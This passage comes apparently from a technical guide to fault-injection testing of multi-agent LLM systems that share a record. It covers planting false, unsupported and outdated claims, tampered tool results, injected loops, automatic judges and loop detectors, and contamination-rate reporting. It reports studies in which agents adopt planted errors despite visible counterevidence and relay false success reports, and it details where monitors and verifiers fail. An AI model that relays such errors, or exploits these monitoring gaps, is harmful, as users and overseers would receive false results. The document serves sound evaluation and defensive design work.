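A false claim contradicts the evidence, and an unsupported claim goes beyond it. An outdated claim was once true, but newer evidence has replaced it. To test all of these, the bridge record needs a few more sources, two of them with dates:

```json
[
  { "id": "e3", "published": "2019-12-01",
    "text": "The bridge is closed to lorries." },
  { "id": "e4", "published": "2025-12-01",
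    "text": "The bridge is open to lorries again." },
  { "id": "e5", "text": "The bridge has two lanes and a footpath." }
]
```

The verifier should mark each claim in the left-hand column "unsupported" and its partner on the right "supported".

| Injected claim | Reason to reject it | Matched claim to approve |
|---|---|---|
| False: "The bridge opened in 1923", citing e1 | e1 gives the date as May 1932 | "The bridge opened in 1932", citing e1 |
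| Unsupported: "The bridge has two lanes", citing e1 before e5 is in the record | e1 does not mention lanes | The same sentence, citing e5 |
| Outdated: "Lorries may not use the bridge", citing e3 | e4 is newer, and the ban has ended | "Lorries may use the bridge", citing e4 |

All these claims satisfy the schema. A stricter schema could require a four-digit year, but it would accept both 1923 and 1932. Code could also check that e1 exists, and that check would pass. Only a reader who understands both the claim and its source can tell whether the source supports the claim. Even that isn't enough for the outdated claim, which e3 fully supports. The verifier has to look for a newer source that the claim doesn't cite.

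The unsupported claim and its partner deliberately use the same sentence. A verifier that approves anything that sounds reasonable will approve both, and an overcautious one will reject both.

If a test injects false claims without matched true ones, a verifier that rejects claims at random can look like a good filter. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for deciding which claims enter a memory shared by six agents. As the judge, Llama-3.1-8B admitted only 32.5% of the false claims, but also only 32.3% of the true ones. Claude Opus 5 admitted 47.3% of the false claims and 43.5% of the true ones. A rule that required two independent sources did even worse, admitting a smaller share of the true claims than of the false ones with all four models tested. Such a rule blocks a true claim that has only one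 source, while reworded copies of a single false claim can pass for separate sources.

### How convincing should the claim be?

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what 14 models received from a web search, a second agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They measured adoption as the share of cases in which the wrong content reached the agent and then appeared in its final answer. For web search, they tried several kinds of wrong answer, shown here with their examples for the chancellor of Germany.

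| Wrong answer | Example | Average adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Once correct, or easily confused with the right answer | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% |
| Invented name or implausible value | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Correct answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% |

The choice of wrong answer alone changed the adoption rate more than fivefold, so PatchBoard's single false-claim rate is hard to interpret without examples of the claims. In the bridge test, 1923 is a convincing error because it looks like a typo, and 1723 would probably be easier to catch.

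Some adoption is reasonable, because agents search the web for information they lack. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. With the most convincing errors, the override rate averaged 56.4% for web search, 33.5% for code and 26.8% for document summaries. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the wrong answers.

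Many models used the wrong answer even after identifying a problem with it. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong result from the code tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of cases and contained the correct value in 64.2%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted wrong content included a warning to the user. A tester who counts doubts in the reasoning as successful detection would therefore overrate these agents.

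*AgentCheck* (July 2026) found that agents handled failed tool calls much better than bad data. In one bad-data test, the task was to find India's current population, and the injector replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result still included the figure's year. Two of the five agent configurations gave an up-to-date figure, but the other three presented the census figure as current.

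Simple repairs do little against this kind of data. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five configurations, automatic retries raised the pass count for timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but the pass count for stale data stayed at 3 or 4 whichever repair the testers tried.

AgentCheck also has a fault called "false claim", which agents passed 9.8 times out of 10 on average, compared with 5.0 for stale data. The false claims were fabricated facts planted in tool results as a security attack, so they may have been easier to spot than an old but genuine statistic. The pass check also looks for fixed patterns and may have missed some rewordings. Because each fault has only ten scenarios, its name is a poor guide to its difficulty.

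### Did the agent see the evidence in time?

Yang and colleagues used one fixed wrong answer for each search question, so searching again would tend to return the same error. The agent could check that answer only against its own memory. The bridge verifier, however, can read e1. If it still approves 1923, it has failed to use available evidence, which is a different fault from trusting a bad tool.

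He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a benchmark around this difference. Published in October 2026, it uses two customer-service simulations, an online shop and an airline, in which a single agent talks to a simulated customer and reads or changes records through tools. Each test case has a fault contract, which names the false assertion, the fact it concerns and the observations that refute it. A contract for the false bridge claim could look like this:

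```json
{
  "false_assertion": "The bridge opened in 1923.",
  "affected_fact": "opening year of the Harrow Lane bridge",
  "counterevidence": ["e1"],
  "why_sufficient": "e1 gives the opening date as May 1932",
  "how_to_obtain": "read /evidence/0/text"
}
```

Information counts as counterevidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false claim, concerns the same thing at the same point in time, and is unaffected by the injection. It must also be enough, together with what the agent already knows about the task, to contradict the claim.

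He and colleagues then compare two steps in each run. *T*_E is the step at which the counterevidence becomes visible to the agent, and *T*_S is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, rightly or wrongly. Telling the customer the fact counts as using it, but looking it up does not.

- before use: *T*_E < *T*_S
- after use: *T*_S < *T*_E
- never: the counterevidence does not appear in the run

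Only runs in the "before use" group can show that an agent relied on a false claim despite seeing evidence against it. He and colleagues included a case in the benchmark only if they had a recorded run in which an agent's ordinary tool calls revealed the counterevidence before the agent used the claim. This showed that an agent could find the evidence in time, but each agent still chose whether to look.

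In Zhang and colleagues' PatchBoard design, the verifier may also receive only a reference to a piece of evidence and have to request the text. Their reported false-claim rate of 0.43 does not separate claims the verifier accepted after reading the evidence from claims it accepted without reading it.

SSCBench has four kinds of fault, which He and colleagues call operators:

| Operator | What the injector does | What refutes it |
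|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | Moves the return flight to an earlier date | The outbound flight in the same reply, since nobody returns before leaving |
| PaySource | Changes the type of payment | The payment identifier in the same reply |
| ItemOption | Swaps an option on an ordered item, such as its variant | The product record, once the agent has matched it to the item |
| WriteEffect | Drops an update but reports success | The unchanged reservation, if the agent reads it again |

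The experiment used 30 cases for each operator and five agent configurations, based on deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro, gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-5.6-terra and claude-sonnet-5. Each configuration faced faults only in tasks it had solved without them. The first three configurations ran each case three times and the other two ran each case once, giving 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use the first run of each case, and the table includes the 531 first runs in which the agent used the affected fact.

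| Operator | Evidence before use | After use | Never | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption count for ItemOption is out of a smaller total because it leaves out control cases.

Every agent accepted the impossible return date, although the evidence against it was in the same reply. To notice the error, an agent had to compare two dates and draw the conclusion itself. Comparing 1923 with a source that gives 1932 is easier, so a tester should not expect the same acceptance rate for the bridge claim. But the result shows that an agent may miss an indirect contradiction even when it has been given the evidence.

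### A reported success that changed nothing

WriteEffect is the closest of the four to a fault in a shared record. A customer asks to change a flight, and the tool reports that the change succeeded, but the reservation stays as it was. An agent can detect the error by reading the reservation again. In the bridge example, the tester would tell the verifier that its approval of c1 had been accepted while leaving the status at "unverified".

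In 101 of the 141 WriteEffect runs (72%), the agent adopted the false report. Of those 101 agents, 17 had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the report, 27 saw it only afterwards, and 57 never saw it.

In 57 of the 141 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation before it would have used the false report, and it still adopted the report in 17 of them (30%). In the other 84 runs, every agent adopted the report. Agents that did not check in time therefore account for more of the overall 72% adoption rate than agents that ignored what they had read.

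The two problems also occurred in different models. DeepSeek-v4-pro did not see the counterevidence in any of its 30 runs and adopted the false report every time, so those runs don't show how it would have treated the evidence. GPT-5.6-luna saw the counterevidence before use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the report once. At least 13 of the 17 adoptions despite earlier evidence came from deepseek-flash, so the 30% comes mostly from one model.

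Agents that check may be more careful overall, so comparing these groups does not prove that checking prevents agents from adopting the false claim. He and colleagues obtained stronger evidence from an experiment with four of the configurations. They removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, and compared 115 pairs of runs.

| Out of 115 runs | With the cue | Without the cue |
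|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation again | 61 | 18 |
| Counterevidence visible before use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the false report | 76 | 115 |

He and colleagues caution that the experiment does not isolate the arrival of evidence as the cause. Still, the effect is very large for a small interface change, and designers of a shared record could copy the cue by showing an agent the updated field after each accepted patch.

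Seeing the evidence late still helped some agents correct themselves. By the end of the run, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation after use no longer stood by the false report. Of the 17 that had seen it before use, only 3 had changed their position. But changing a statement doesn't undo an action, so the tester should record separately whether the agent avoided the error, withdrew it later or repaired its effects.

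### Can an automatic judge detect adoption?

He and colleagues also tested whether software could find these events in the logs. Three people independently labelled 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared several automatic methods with the human labels.

| Method | Adoptions found | Precision | Exact step of first reliance found |
|---|---|---|---|
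| Schema validator | 0% | none flagged | 0% |
| Language model reading the run | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Language model with the fault contract | 83% | 81% | 49% |
| AgentRx, a failure-diagnosis tool, adapted to the contract | 82% | 82% | 51% |
| Rules derived from clean database states | 84% | 72% | 0% |

Precision is the share of flagged runs in which the agent had adopted the fault. The schema validator flagged nothing because every injected value had a valid form. The rules derived from database states usually raised an alarm near the right step, but never exactly on it.

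The other methods often reported that an agent had adopted a fault when the fault was only present. The database rules flagged 29 of the 32 faulted runs in which the agent had not adopted the fault, but none of the 40 clean runs, so a test on clean runs alone would have shown no false positives. A judge therefore also needs to be checked on runs where the agent received the fault but did not adopt it.

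AgentRx found 93% of the cases where an agent adopted a false claim when counterevidence appeared before the agent used the claim, 90% when it appeared afterwards, and only 9% when it never appeared. A log without a contradiction looks like an ordinary successful run, so a judge that reads only the log can miss the error for the same reason the agent did.

Judges do better with a narrower question. Yang and colleagues asked a language model whether the final answer used a particular false value, and it agreed with people in 98.5% of 200 checked cases. The method He and colleagues developed follows the fault contract through the log event by event, and it matched the human label for adoption in 111 of 120 runs. In the bridge record, a program can count false approvals exactly by reading the status of c2. The tester needs a judge only for adoption in free text, such as the final report, and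 should give the judge the injected sentence to look for.

### Do required citations keep false claims out?

Requiring a source for every claim mainly keeps out fabricated claims. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of agent teams. The model labelled tracking the source of each stored fact as the most direct remedy for 20 of them, mostly cases in which an agent had fabricated something. Nobody reran the teams with source tracking in place to test this.

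A false claim that cites a real source can still pass an automated check. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company finances and uses code to check that every citation exists and every number matches a stored calculation. When someone asked about NVIDIA's revenue, the system answered with figures from a sample file about AMD and cited a passage that did not contain the cited sentence. The answer passed because the citation existed and the numbers matched the stored calculations.

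Requiring an exact quotation from the source would partly close this gap, because code can check whether the quoted words appear in e1. But a claim that the bridge opened in 1923 could still quote e1 correctly, so something also has to compare the quotation with the claim.

Labels that rate the source have produced mixed results. Li and colleagues tested a rule that admitted only claims backed by a recent, authoritative source with no contradiction. The rule admitted 12% to 16% of the false claims, fewer than most other rules, but only 13% to 48% of the true ones. It relied on the declared type of each source, so a false claim labelled as authoritative could pass. Yang and colleagues added reliability labels to altered search results. Although the "Low" labels were always correct, they reduced adoption only from 75.4% to 70.3%.

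For outdated claims, code can compare the dates. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give each of two conflicting claims a score between 0 and 1:

score = (recency + strength of evidence + past reliability of the agent) ÷ 3

The system keeps the claim with the higher score, or both claims if their scores differ by less than 0.05. The agent's stated confidence does not affect the score. Recency starts at 1 and halves over a fixed period, 24 hours by default.

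Suppose the two lorry claims differ only in the age of their sources, seven years for e3 and one year for e4. With the 24-hour setting, both recency values are almost zero, so the scores tie and the outdated claim stays. If recency halves every two years instead, the values are 0.09 and 0.71. A third of the difference is 0.21, so the newer claim wins. The calculation must use the date of the source. If it used the date the agent wrote the claim, an old fact copied today would count as new.

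Keeping both claims avoids some errors but leaves more questions undecided. On a question-answering test, Jlassi and colleagues compared their rule with keeping the latest claim. Their rule reduced the share of decisions that discarded a correct answer for a wrong one from 12.2% to 3.9%, but the system decided only 20.6% of cases instead of 89.5%.

### What does reading the original source add?

If the collector copied the year wrongly into e1, only the original page can reveal the error.

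Rajpurohit and colleagues measured how much checking against the original passage helps catch errors, using 60 questions about company filings. They changed one figure in each passage by 18% or 27% and gave the altered passage to Mistral-7B, a small model. Checking the model's answer against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, and checking it against the original caught 77%. They treat 77% as an upper bound because the experiment always supplied the correct original passage, which a real system would have to find.

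The check was also crude, since it only tested whether the same figure appeared somewhere in the passage. Mistral-7B was wrong half the time on unaltered passages, and neither version of the check caught any of those errors, because the model had picked a real figure from the wrong place. A verifier has to check whether the source gives 1932 as the opening year, because a page about the bridge may mention 1923 for some other reason.

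Asking the same model several times does not replace a second source. On the unaltered passages, five answers from Mistral-7B agreed 55% of the time on average, and the majority answer was right half the time. On the altered passages, agreement rose slightly to 59%, but the majority answer was never right.

### Can a verifier agent repeat the same mistake?

The best argument for a separate verifier is that many teams of agents fail to use evidence they already have. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of these. According to the annotations, an independent judge that read the unused evidence would have had a chance to catch the problem in 70 of the 95 runs. It might not have caught all of them, because He and colleagues' results for the impossible return date show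 that an agent can have the evidence and still fail to recognise the problem.

A general instruction to be careful has a smaller effect. When Yang and colleagues told agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls, average adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code.

A verifier agent may rely on the same evidence as the agent it checks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-5.6-luna checked a result against the first agent's record of its work. The record contained the error, and the verifier approved the result with a score of 0.9998. The stronger GPT-5.6-terra judged that case correctly, but both models approved a database repair after checking it against the database the agent had repaired. Using a stronger model therefore did not reliably prevent the problem.

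Another objection is that verifiers built on similar models may make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are generally accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of judging model. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

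Suppose two verifiers each wrongly approve 40 of 200 false claims, and a claim enters the shared record only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, about 8 false claims enter the record (200 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, all 40 do. With an overlap of 20.6%, taken as the share of the false claims approved by at least one verifier that both approved, about 14 enter. A second verifier would still be well worth having, although it would stop fewer false claims than if the errors were independent.

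The tester can measure this by giving both verifiers the same claims and counting the false ones that both approve. To tell whether shared evidence or a shared model is responsible, the tester can run one set of claims with e1 intact and another with 1923 written into e1 as well. Replacing the verifier's model while e1 is intact shows whether the model was the problem. With e1 altered, the tester can compare a verifier that sees only e1 with one that can open the original page.

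## What does injecting a repeating or oscillating loop test?

Injecting a loop tests whether the system detects when its agents are working without making progress and then stops them. PatchBoard stopped 96% of the loops in its test. But a high rate is easy to reach, because a five-step limit would stop every loop along with most of the useful work. The test therefore has to measure how soon the system stops a loop and how often it stops runs that are only slow.

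### What counts as a loop?

| Loop | Example on the bridge record |
|---|---|
| Repeated no-op | The verifier replaces "unverified" with "unverified", again and again |
| Two-state oscillation | The status of c1 alternates between "unverified" and "supported" |
| Longer cycle | The status goes from "unverified" to "supported" to "unsupported" and back to "unverified" |
| Reworded loop | The extractor appends "The bridge opened in 1932", then "1932 was the year the bridge opened", and so on |

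In a reworded loop, the agents keep changing their wording but gain no new information. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" in sales negotiations, where the other side rejects a fluent message and the agent repeats the same approach in different words.

No single update in these examples has to break a rule, so the tester counts stopped loops instead of bad updates:

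halt rate = loops stopped within the stated limit ÷ loops that reached the system

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. In its runs with Qwen3-8B, a small model, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new. A detector that checked only the calls would have flagged all of those as loops.

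### How is a loop injected?

The injector has to force the repetition because agents don't reliably loop by themselves. When Chen and colleagues returned Qwen3-8B to 250 points where a recorded run had looped, it chose the looping action again only 15.6% of the time.

The simplest way to inject a repeating loop is to save one no-op update and send it in place of each later proposal. Replaying a real approval is harder because the patch may depend on the current state. In the bridge example, the verifier's patch first tests that the status is still "unverified", so a second copy fails that test and the loop becomes a series of rejections.

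To create an oscillation, the injector alternates two patches that reverse each other. The patches can come from two agents, but both need permission to change the field. If the extractor sends one, the write contract blocks it, and the test measures permissions instead of loop detection. In the bridge team, only the verifier role may change a status, so the tester can use two verifiers.

The injector can also leave the proposals unchanged and return the same tool result every time. If each search returns the same page, the collector may keep searching. Some collectors will stop searching at once, and those runs don't belong in the halt rate because they contain no loop to halt.

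A gentler method is to hide the agent's latest action from it. Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest tool call and its result at 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs. The model then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. Agents that see only part of a shared record could repeat calls for the same reason, without any injection.

### When should the injector let go?

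Forcing the loop until the run ends is enough to test the stopping rule, but it is an unfair test of a system that retries or calls another agent before stopping, because the injector overwrites whatever the new agent proposes.

A better plan is to force the same fixed number of repeats on every system and then pass proposals through unchanged. The number has to be high enough to reach the least sensitive system's threshold. The injector should stop forcing repeats earlier if the system responds, for example by switching agents. Once the forced repeats end, the system may halt the run, the agents may resume useful work, or the loop may continue. The tester should record these outcomes separately, and also note when an agent breaks out of the loop before the system responds, because the detector did not cause that recovery.

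A model may escape a loop too late to finish its task. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model had to open a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. It eventually broke out of its loops, but by then it had often used up its allowed steps.

### How does a detector find a loop?

A detector for a shared record can work like this after each update:

1. Copy the committed state and remove fields that change without any progress, such as timestamps and step numbers.
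2. Write the rest in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, and compute its hash.
3. Compare the hash with those of recent states.
4. If it matches one of them, add one to the repeat count. If it doesn't, set the count back to zero.
5. When the count reaches a threshold, retry with an explanation, switch to another agent or halt.

The choice of fields in step 1 affects which states count as repeats. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, leave out the agent's history and the step number because both change even when the agent is stuck. But leaving out too much can make progress look like a loop. For example, if the verifier withdraws its approval of c1 because a new source contradicts it, a hash that leaves out the evidence may match an earlier state, even though the team now has new evidence.

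Now let A be the record with c1 "unverified" and B the same record with c1 "supported". The oscillation A, B, A, B continues as follows:

| Update | State after the update | Seen recently? | Repeat count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | – | 0 |
| 1 | B | No | 0 |
| 2 | A | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | B | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | A | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | B | Yes | 4 |

With a threshold of 2, the system acts after the third update, and with a threshold of 4, it acts after the fifth. Zhang and colleagues list both values among PatchBoard's settings but do not say which they used for the loop test.

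### Which cycles fit in a window of three?

The published description of PatchBoard does not specify whether the three hashes in its window include the current state's, which determines whether the system detects some loops at all.

Let C be the record with c1 "unsupported", and take the sequence A, B, C, A. A detector that compares the second A with the three previous states, A, B and C, finds a match. If the three-state window includes the current state, it holds B, C and the second A, so the first A has dropped out and the detector finds no match.

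| Length of cycle | Sequence | Current state not counted | Current state counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no-op) | A, A | Detected | Detected |
| 2 | A, B, A | Detected | Detected |
| 3 | A, B, C, A | Detected | Missed |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, A | Missed | Missed |

A window of *w* hashes detects cycles of up to *w* states if the current state is not counted, and up to *w* − 1 if it is. A tester without access to the code can tell which rule applies by injecting a three-state cycle. The mix of cycle lengths also affects the score. PatchBoard failed to stop about 8 of its 200 loops, and eight cycles too long for the window would be enough to explain those failures.

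Detectors that compare actions have the same limit. *CANDID* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent with a rule that looks for repeated patterns of two to four actions, using a window of five earlier actions. Adding the proposed action makes six, which is enough for a three-action pattern to occur twice. A four-action pattern would need eight, so the rule would miss it unless the cycle check has a longer window of its own. When the rule finds a possible loop, the system asks the model for a second opinion without showing it the rule's evidence.

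A window of any size will miss a reworded loop, because each new wording gives a new hash. For the bridge record, the designers could track progress directly and stop the team after, say, twenty updates that add no new source and settle no claim.

### Does stopping the repetition solve the problem?

Yu and colleagues tested this with Jev, a fast model that picks actions from a list without writing out its reasoning. Their detector counts how often Jev has taken the same action in the same state, because an action can be worth repeating once the state has changed. When Jev proposes an action for the third time in the same state, a larger language model takes over for up to two actions.

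On MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, the results over 100 tasks were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Actions repeated beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 39 | 5,462 |
| Block the repeated action and take Jev's next choice | 62 | 42 |
| Let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take over briefly | 97 | 282 |

Blocking removed nearly all the excess repetition, yet 38 tasks remained unsolved. A tester who counted only repeated actions would have ranked blocking first.

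On 60 additional tasks from three benchmarks, the system solved 53 when help came after two repetitions and 47 when it came after three. The longer wait also raised the number of calls to the larger model from 833 to 975. When help came after a single occurrence, the system also solved 53 tasks but made 1,006 calls. With only 20 tasks per benchmark, these differences are suggestive at best.

Blocking repeated calls may not change what the agent tries to do. Chen and colleagues added software that refused duplicate calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the software. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, documentation from a service that gives developers access to many models, warns that a model can retry a blocked call forever unless there is also a rule for stopping. OpenRouter's recommended defaults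 are to log the repetition at two identical calls, block at three and stop at six.

### Infinite loops in agent software

Ordinary code can also trap agents in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a search for such loops in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, all written in Python with one of eight common agent frameworks.

The tool IAL-Scan reads a project's code without running it. It first translates the code into a common form, because each framework connects agents and tools differently. It then maps which steps can lead to which others and looks for paths that return to their starting point. A path is suspicious if it repeatedly calls a model or tool, or keeps enlarging the stored history, and no firm limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a firm limit, because the model may never produce that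 output.

The tool found 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 narrowed to 74. Two researchers then inspected the code and confirmed 68 infinite-loop failures in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations without a turn limit between agents (14).

The frameworks already offer iteration limits, such as "max_iterations" in LangChain and "max_turns" in the OpenAI Agents SDK, and LangGraph and CrewAI have similar settings. But developers sometimes leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, an agent may stop after ten turns on each call, but the program never ends because an outer loop keeps calling the agent.

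Two of the confirmed failures show how a different fault can start a loop. In a project called LiteRAG, a planner ignores parsing errors and keeps asking the model for a plan until the reply parses and passes a check. Injecting malformed JSON into every reply would keep it running indefinitely. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. If every reply were empty, it would also loop indefinitely, and the conversation would get longer and more expensive with each call.

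The 68 failures are a minimum. When Hou and colleagues checked alerts from two other methods, they found seven more that IAL-Scan had missed. They also excluded loops visible only in the meaning of the text, such as those that repeat the same content in different words.

An iteration limit is still useful because it stops even loops that hash comparison cannot detect. However, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that general limits took effect much too late, whereas comparing each tool call and its arguments caught stuck agents within three repetitions.

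### Can a language model spot the loop in a log?

In August 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Agentic Executions Fail* with AgentChaosBench, which measures how well models can diagnose a fault from a log. It is separate from AgentChaos, despite the similar name. One of its ten fault types is a loop, which covers five applications with five inputs each.

The injector uses a retry to make an agent repeat the same tool call. The repeated call has its own fixed arguments, to disturb the agent's other work as little as possible. An automatic check compares the log with a clean run of the same input and confirms that at least three calls have the same tool name and input. Because the number of retries is limited, the loop ends by itself, so the benchmark can't provide a halt rate.

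Five language models ranked the likely faults using compact logs that showed how often each identical call had occurred. The loop was among a model's top three guesses in only 2 to 12 of the 25 cases, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model, scored lowest. This is a good reason to use ordinary code to count identical calls.

But simply counting identical calls can flag routine activity as a loop. One AgentChaosBench run, which contained a different fault, included 1,591 identical checks of an event queue as part of the framework's normal work. A rule that stopped any run after three identical calls would have ended it almost immediately.

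### How often does the detector stop useful work?

Polling, or repeatedly checking whether something is ready, is hard to tell apart from a loop. The agent may make the same call many times, each time getting "not ready" and leaving the record unchanged, so comparing states doesn't help until the result arrives. The detector must be configured to treat the tool as slow, and a deadline suits it better than a repeat count. OpenRouter lets developers exempt tools that repeat harmlessly. The *Loop Detection* documentation for PraisonAI, another agent framework, describes a separate detector for polling that keeps returning the same result. It gives a warning before it blocks the call.

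False halts matter more when real loops are rare, as an IBM study shows. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant and found unproductive loops in 57. They compared detectors that looked for repeated sequences of steps, similar outputs, or both.

| Detector | Share of bad loops found | Share of alarms that were correct |
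|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences | 88% | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 91% | 16% |
| Both together | 86% | 62% |

The output comparison went wrong mainly on share prices, because long lists of prices for two different companies looked almost the same to it.

The combined detector flagged about 79 runs, of which about 30 had no bad loop. That is a false-alarm rate of 2% across the 1,518 healthy runs, but if the system had halted every flagged run, 38% of the halts would have been mistakes. Both figures are probably too low, because George and colleagues chose the detector's settings using the same runs they scored it on.

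To measure false halts, the tester pairs each loop with a slow run that looks similar but does progress:

| Injected loop | Slow run that should continue |
|---|---|
| The verifier keeps replacing "unverified" with "unverified" | The verifier leaves c1 "unverified" three times while reading a long source, then approves it |
| The status of c1 keeps alternating | The verifier approves c1, withdraws the approval when a new source disagrees, and restores it when another source settles the question |
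| The search returns the same page every time | An archive returns "not ready" four times, then the page |
| The extractor keeps appending the same claim in new words | The extractor appends similar claims from new sources, each with a new detail |

The slow runs must last beyond the detector's threshold. If the system stops after six identical calls and the archive responds on the fifth, the run ends too early to test for false halts.

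### What should the tester report?

The tester should report the halt rate with its limit, such as "within ten updates of the first repeat". If the system has a general step limit, the tester should count halts from that limit separately from those triggered by the loop detector. The false-halt rate is the share of slow but productive runs that the system stopped. The tester should measure both rates with the same settings, since otherwise they could use a strict threshold for one and a lenient threshold for the other.

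The number of steps taken and tokens used before the system halts show how much the delay wasted. In the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, Qwen3-8B took 10.5 more actions on average when it looped than when it didn't, and used about 11,000 more tokens. Harder tasks may account for part of the difference, so a comparison with runs of the same task without an injected loop is more reliable.

Actions outside the record should be counted separately, because stopping a loop doesn't undo them. Yu and colleagues saw this in a cooking game where an agent can ruin an ingredient. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games when it made every decision, but only 83 when it stepped in after a loop. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev.

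The tester should also check that work stopped after the halt. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists programs that continue after a valid stop signal as a separate problem from infinite loops. One user of AutoGen, a framework for agent teams, reported that ending the receiving agent did not end the program. The tester can detect this by looking for model calls logged after the halt.

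The report should also include the system's state after the halt. In the A, B, A, B example, thresholds of 2 and 4 both stop the system at B, with c1 marked "supported". The halt counts as a success, but the next agent will treat the claim as settled even though the verifier reversed its verdict every time. Restoring the state from before the loop would leave c1 "unverified".

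## How should contamination rates be calculated and reported?

The contamination rate covers only applied faults, meaning those that the logs show reached their target:

contamination rate = applied faults that entered committed state ÷ applied faults

Two testers can get very different rates from the same logs, because the rate depends on what each tester counts. The rate also needs an interval showing its precision, and a count of the valid updates that the system wrongly rejected.

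### How much does the denominator matter?

In this invented batch, the injector cuts off the ends of the extractor's replies. The system tries to repair some of them and has the extractor resend others.

| Stage | Faults | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 200 | |
| Applied | 180 | 20 runs ended before the extractor replied |
| Reached the validator | 150 | The system discarded 30 replies and asked for new ones |
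| Entered committed state | 45 | The validator rejected 45, and 60 repairs restored the original content |
| Still present at the end | 27 | Later updates corrected 18 |

These counts give six possible rates:

| Denominator | Entered at any point (45) | Still present at the end (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled faults (200) | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| Applied faults (180) | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Faults that reached the validator (150) | 30.0% | 18.0% |

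The highest rate is more than twice the lowest. Dividing by scheduled faults counts 20 runs that tested nothing. Dividing by the faults that reached the validator works for comparing two validators, but it leaves out the 30 replies that the retry code handled. Applied faults are the best denominator for the main figure because the resulting rate reflects every safeguard after the injection point.

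Some researchers use "contamination rate" for a different quantity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, define it as the share of stored facts that are false. They added equal numbers of true and false facts to real conversations, and a language model scored how well the context supported each fact before it could be stored. Readers can also use the published figures to estimate how many of the added false facts were stored.

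| Test | False share of stored facts | Planted errors stored |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam | 34.1% | About 15 of 50 (30%) |
| MSC-Contam | 36.7% | About 22 of 41 (54%) |

The two tests look almost equal by the first measure, but the system let in a much larger share of the errors in MSC-Contam. In LoCoMo-Contam, it also rejected 42% of the true facts, which raised the share of stored facts that were false. That share falls when agents add more true facts, even if the system blocks no more errors.

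### When does a fault count, and how often?

A fault should count as contamination if it enters the committed state at any point, even if an agent corrects it later, because other agents may have read it in the meantime. Reports should give the contamination rate alongside the number of faults still present at the end, which measures recovery.

Each fault should count once, however many attempts it takes to enter the record. If an agent proposes the same false claim ten times and the system accepts only the last attempt, counting proposals gives a contamination rate of 10%. Counting faults gives 100%, because the claim is now in the record.

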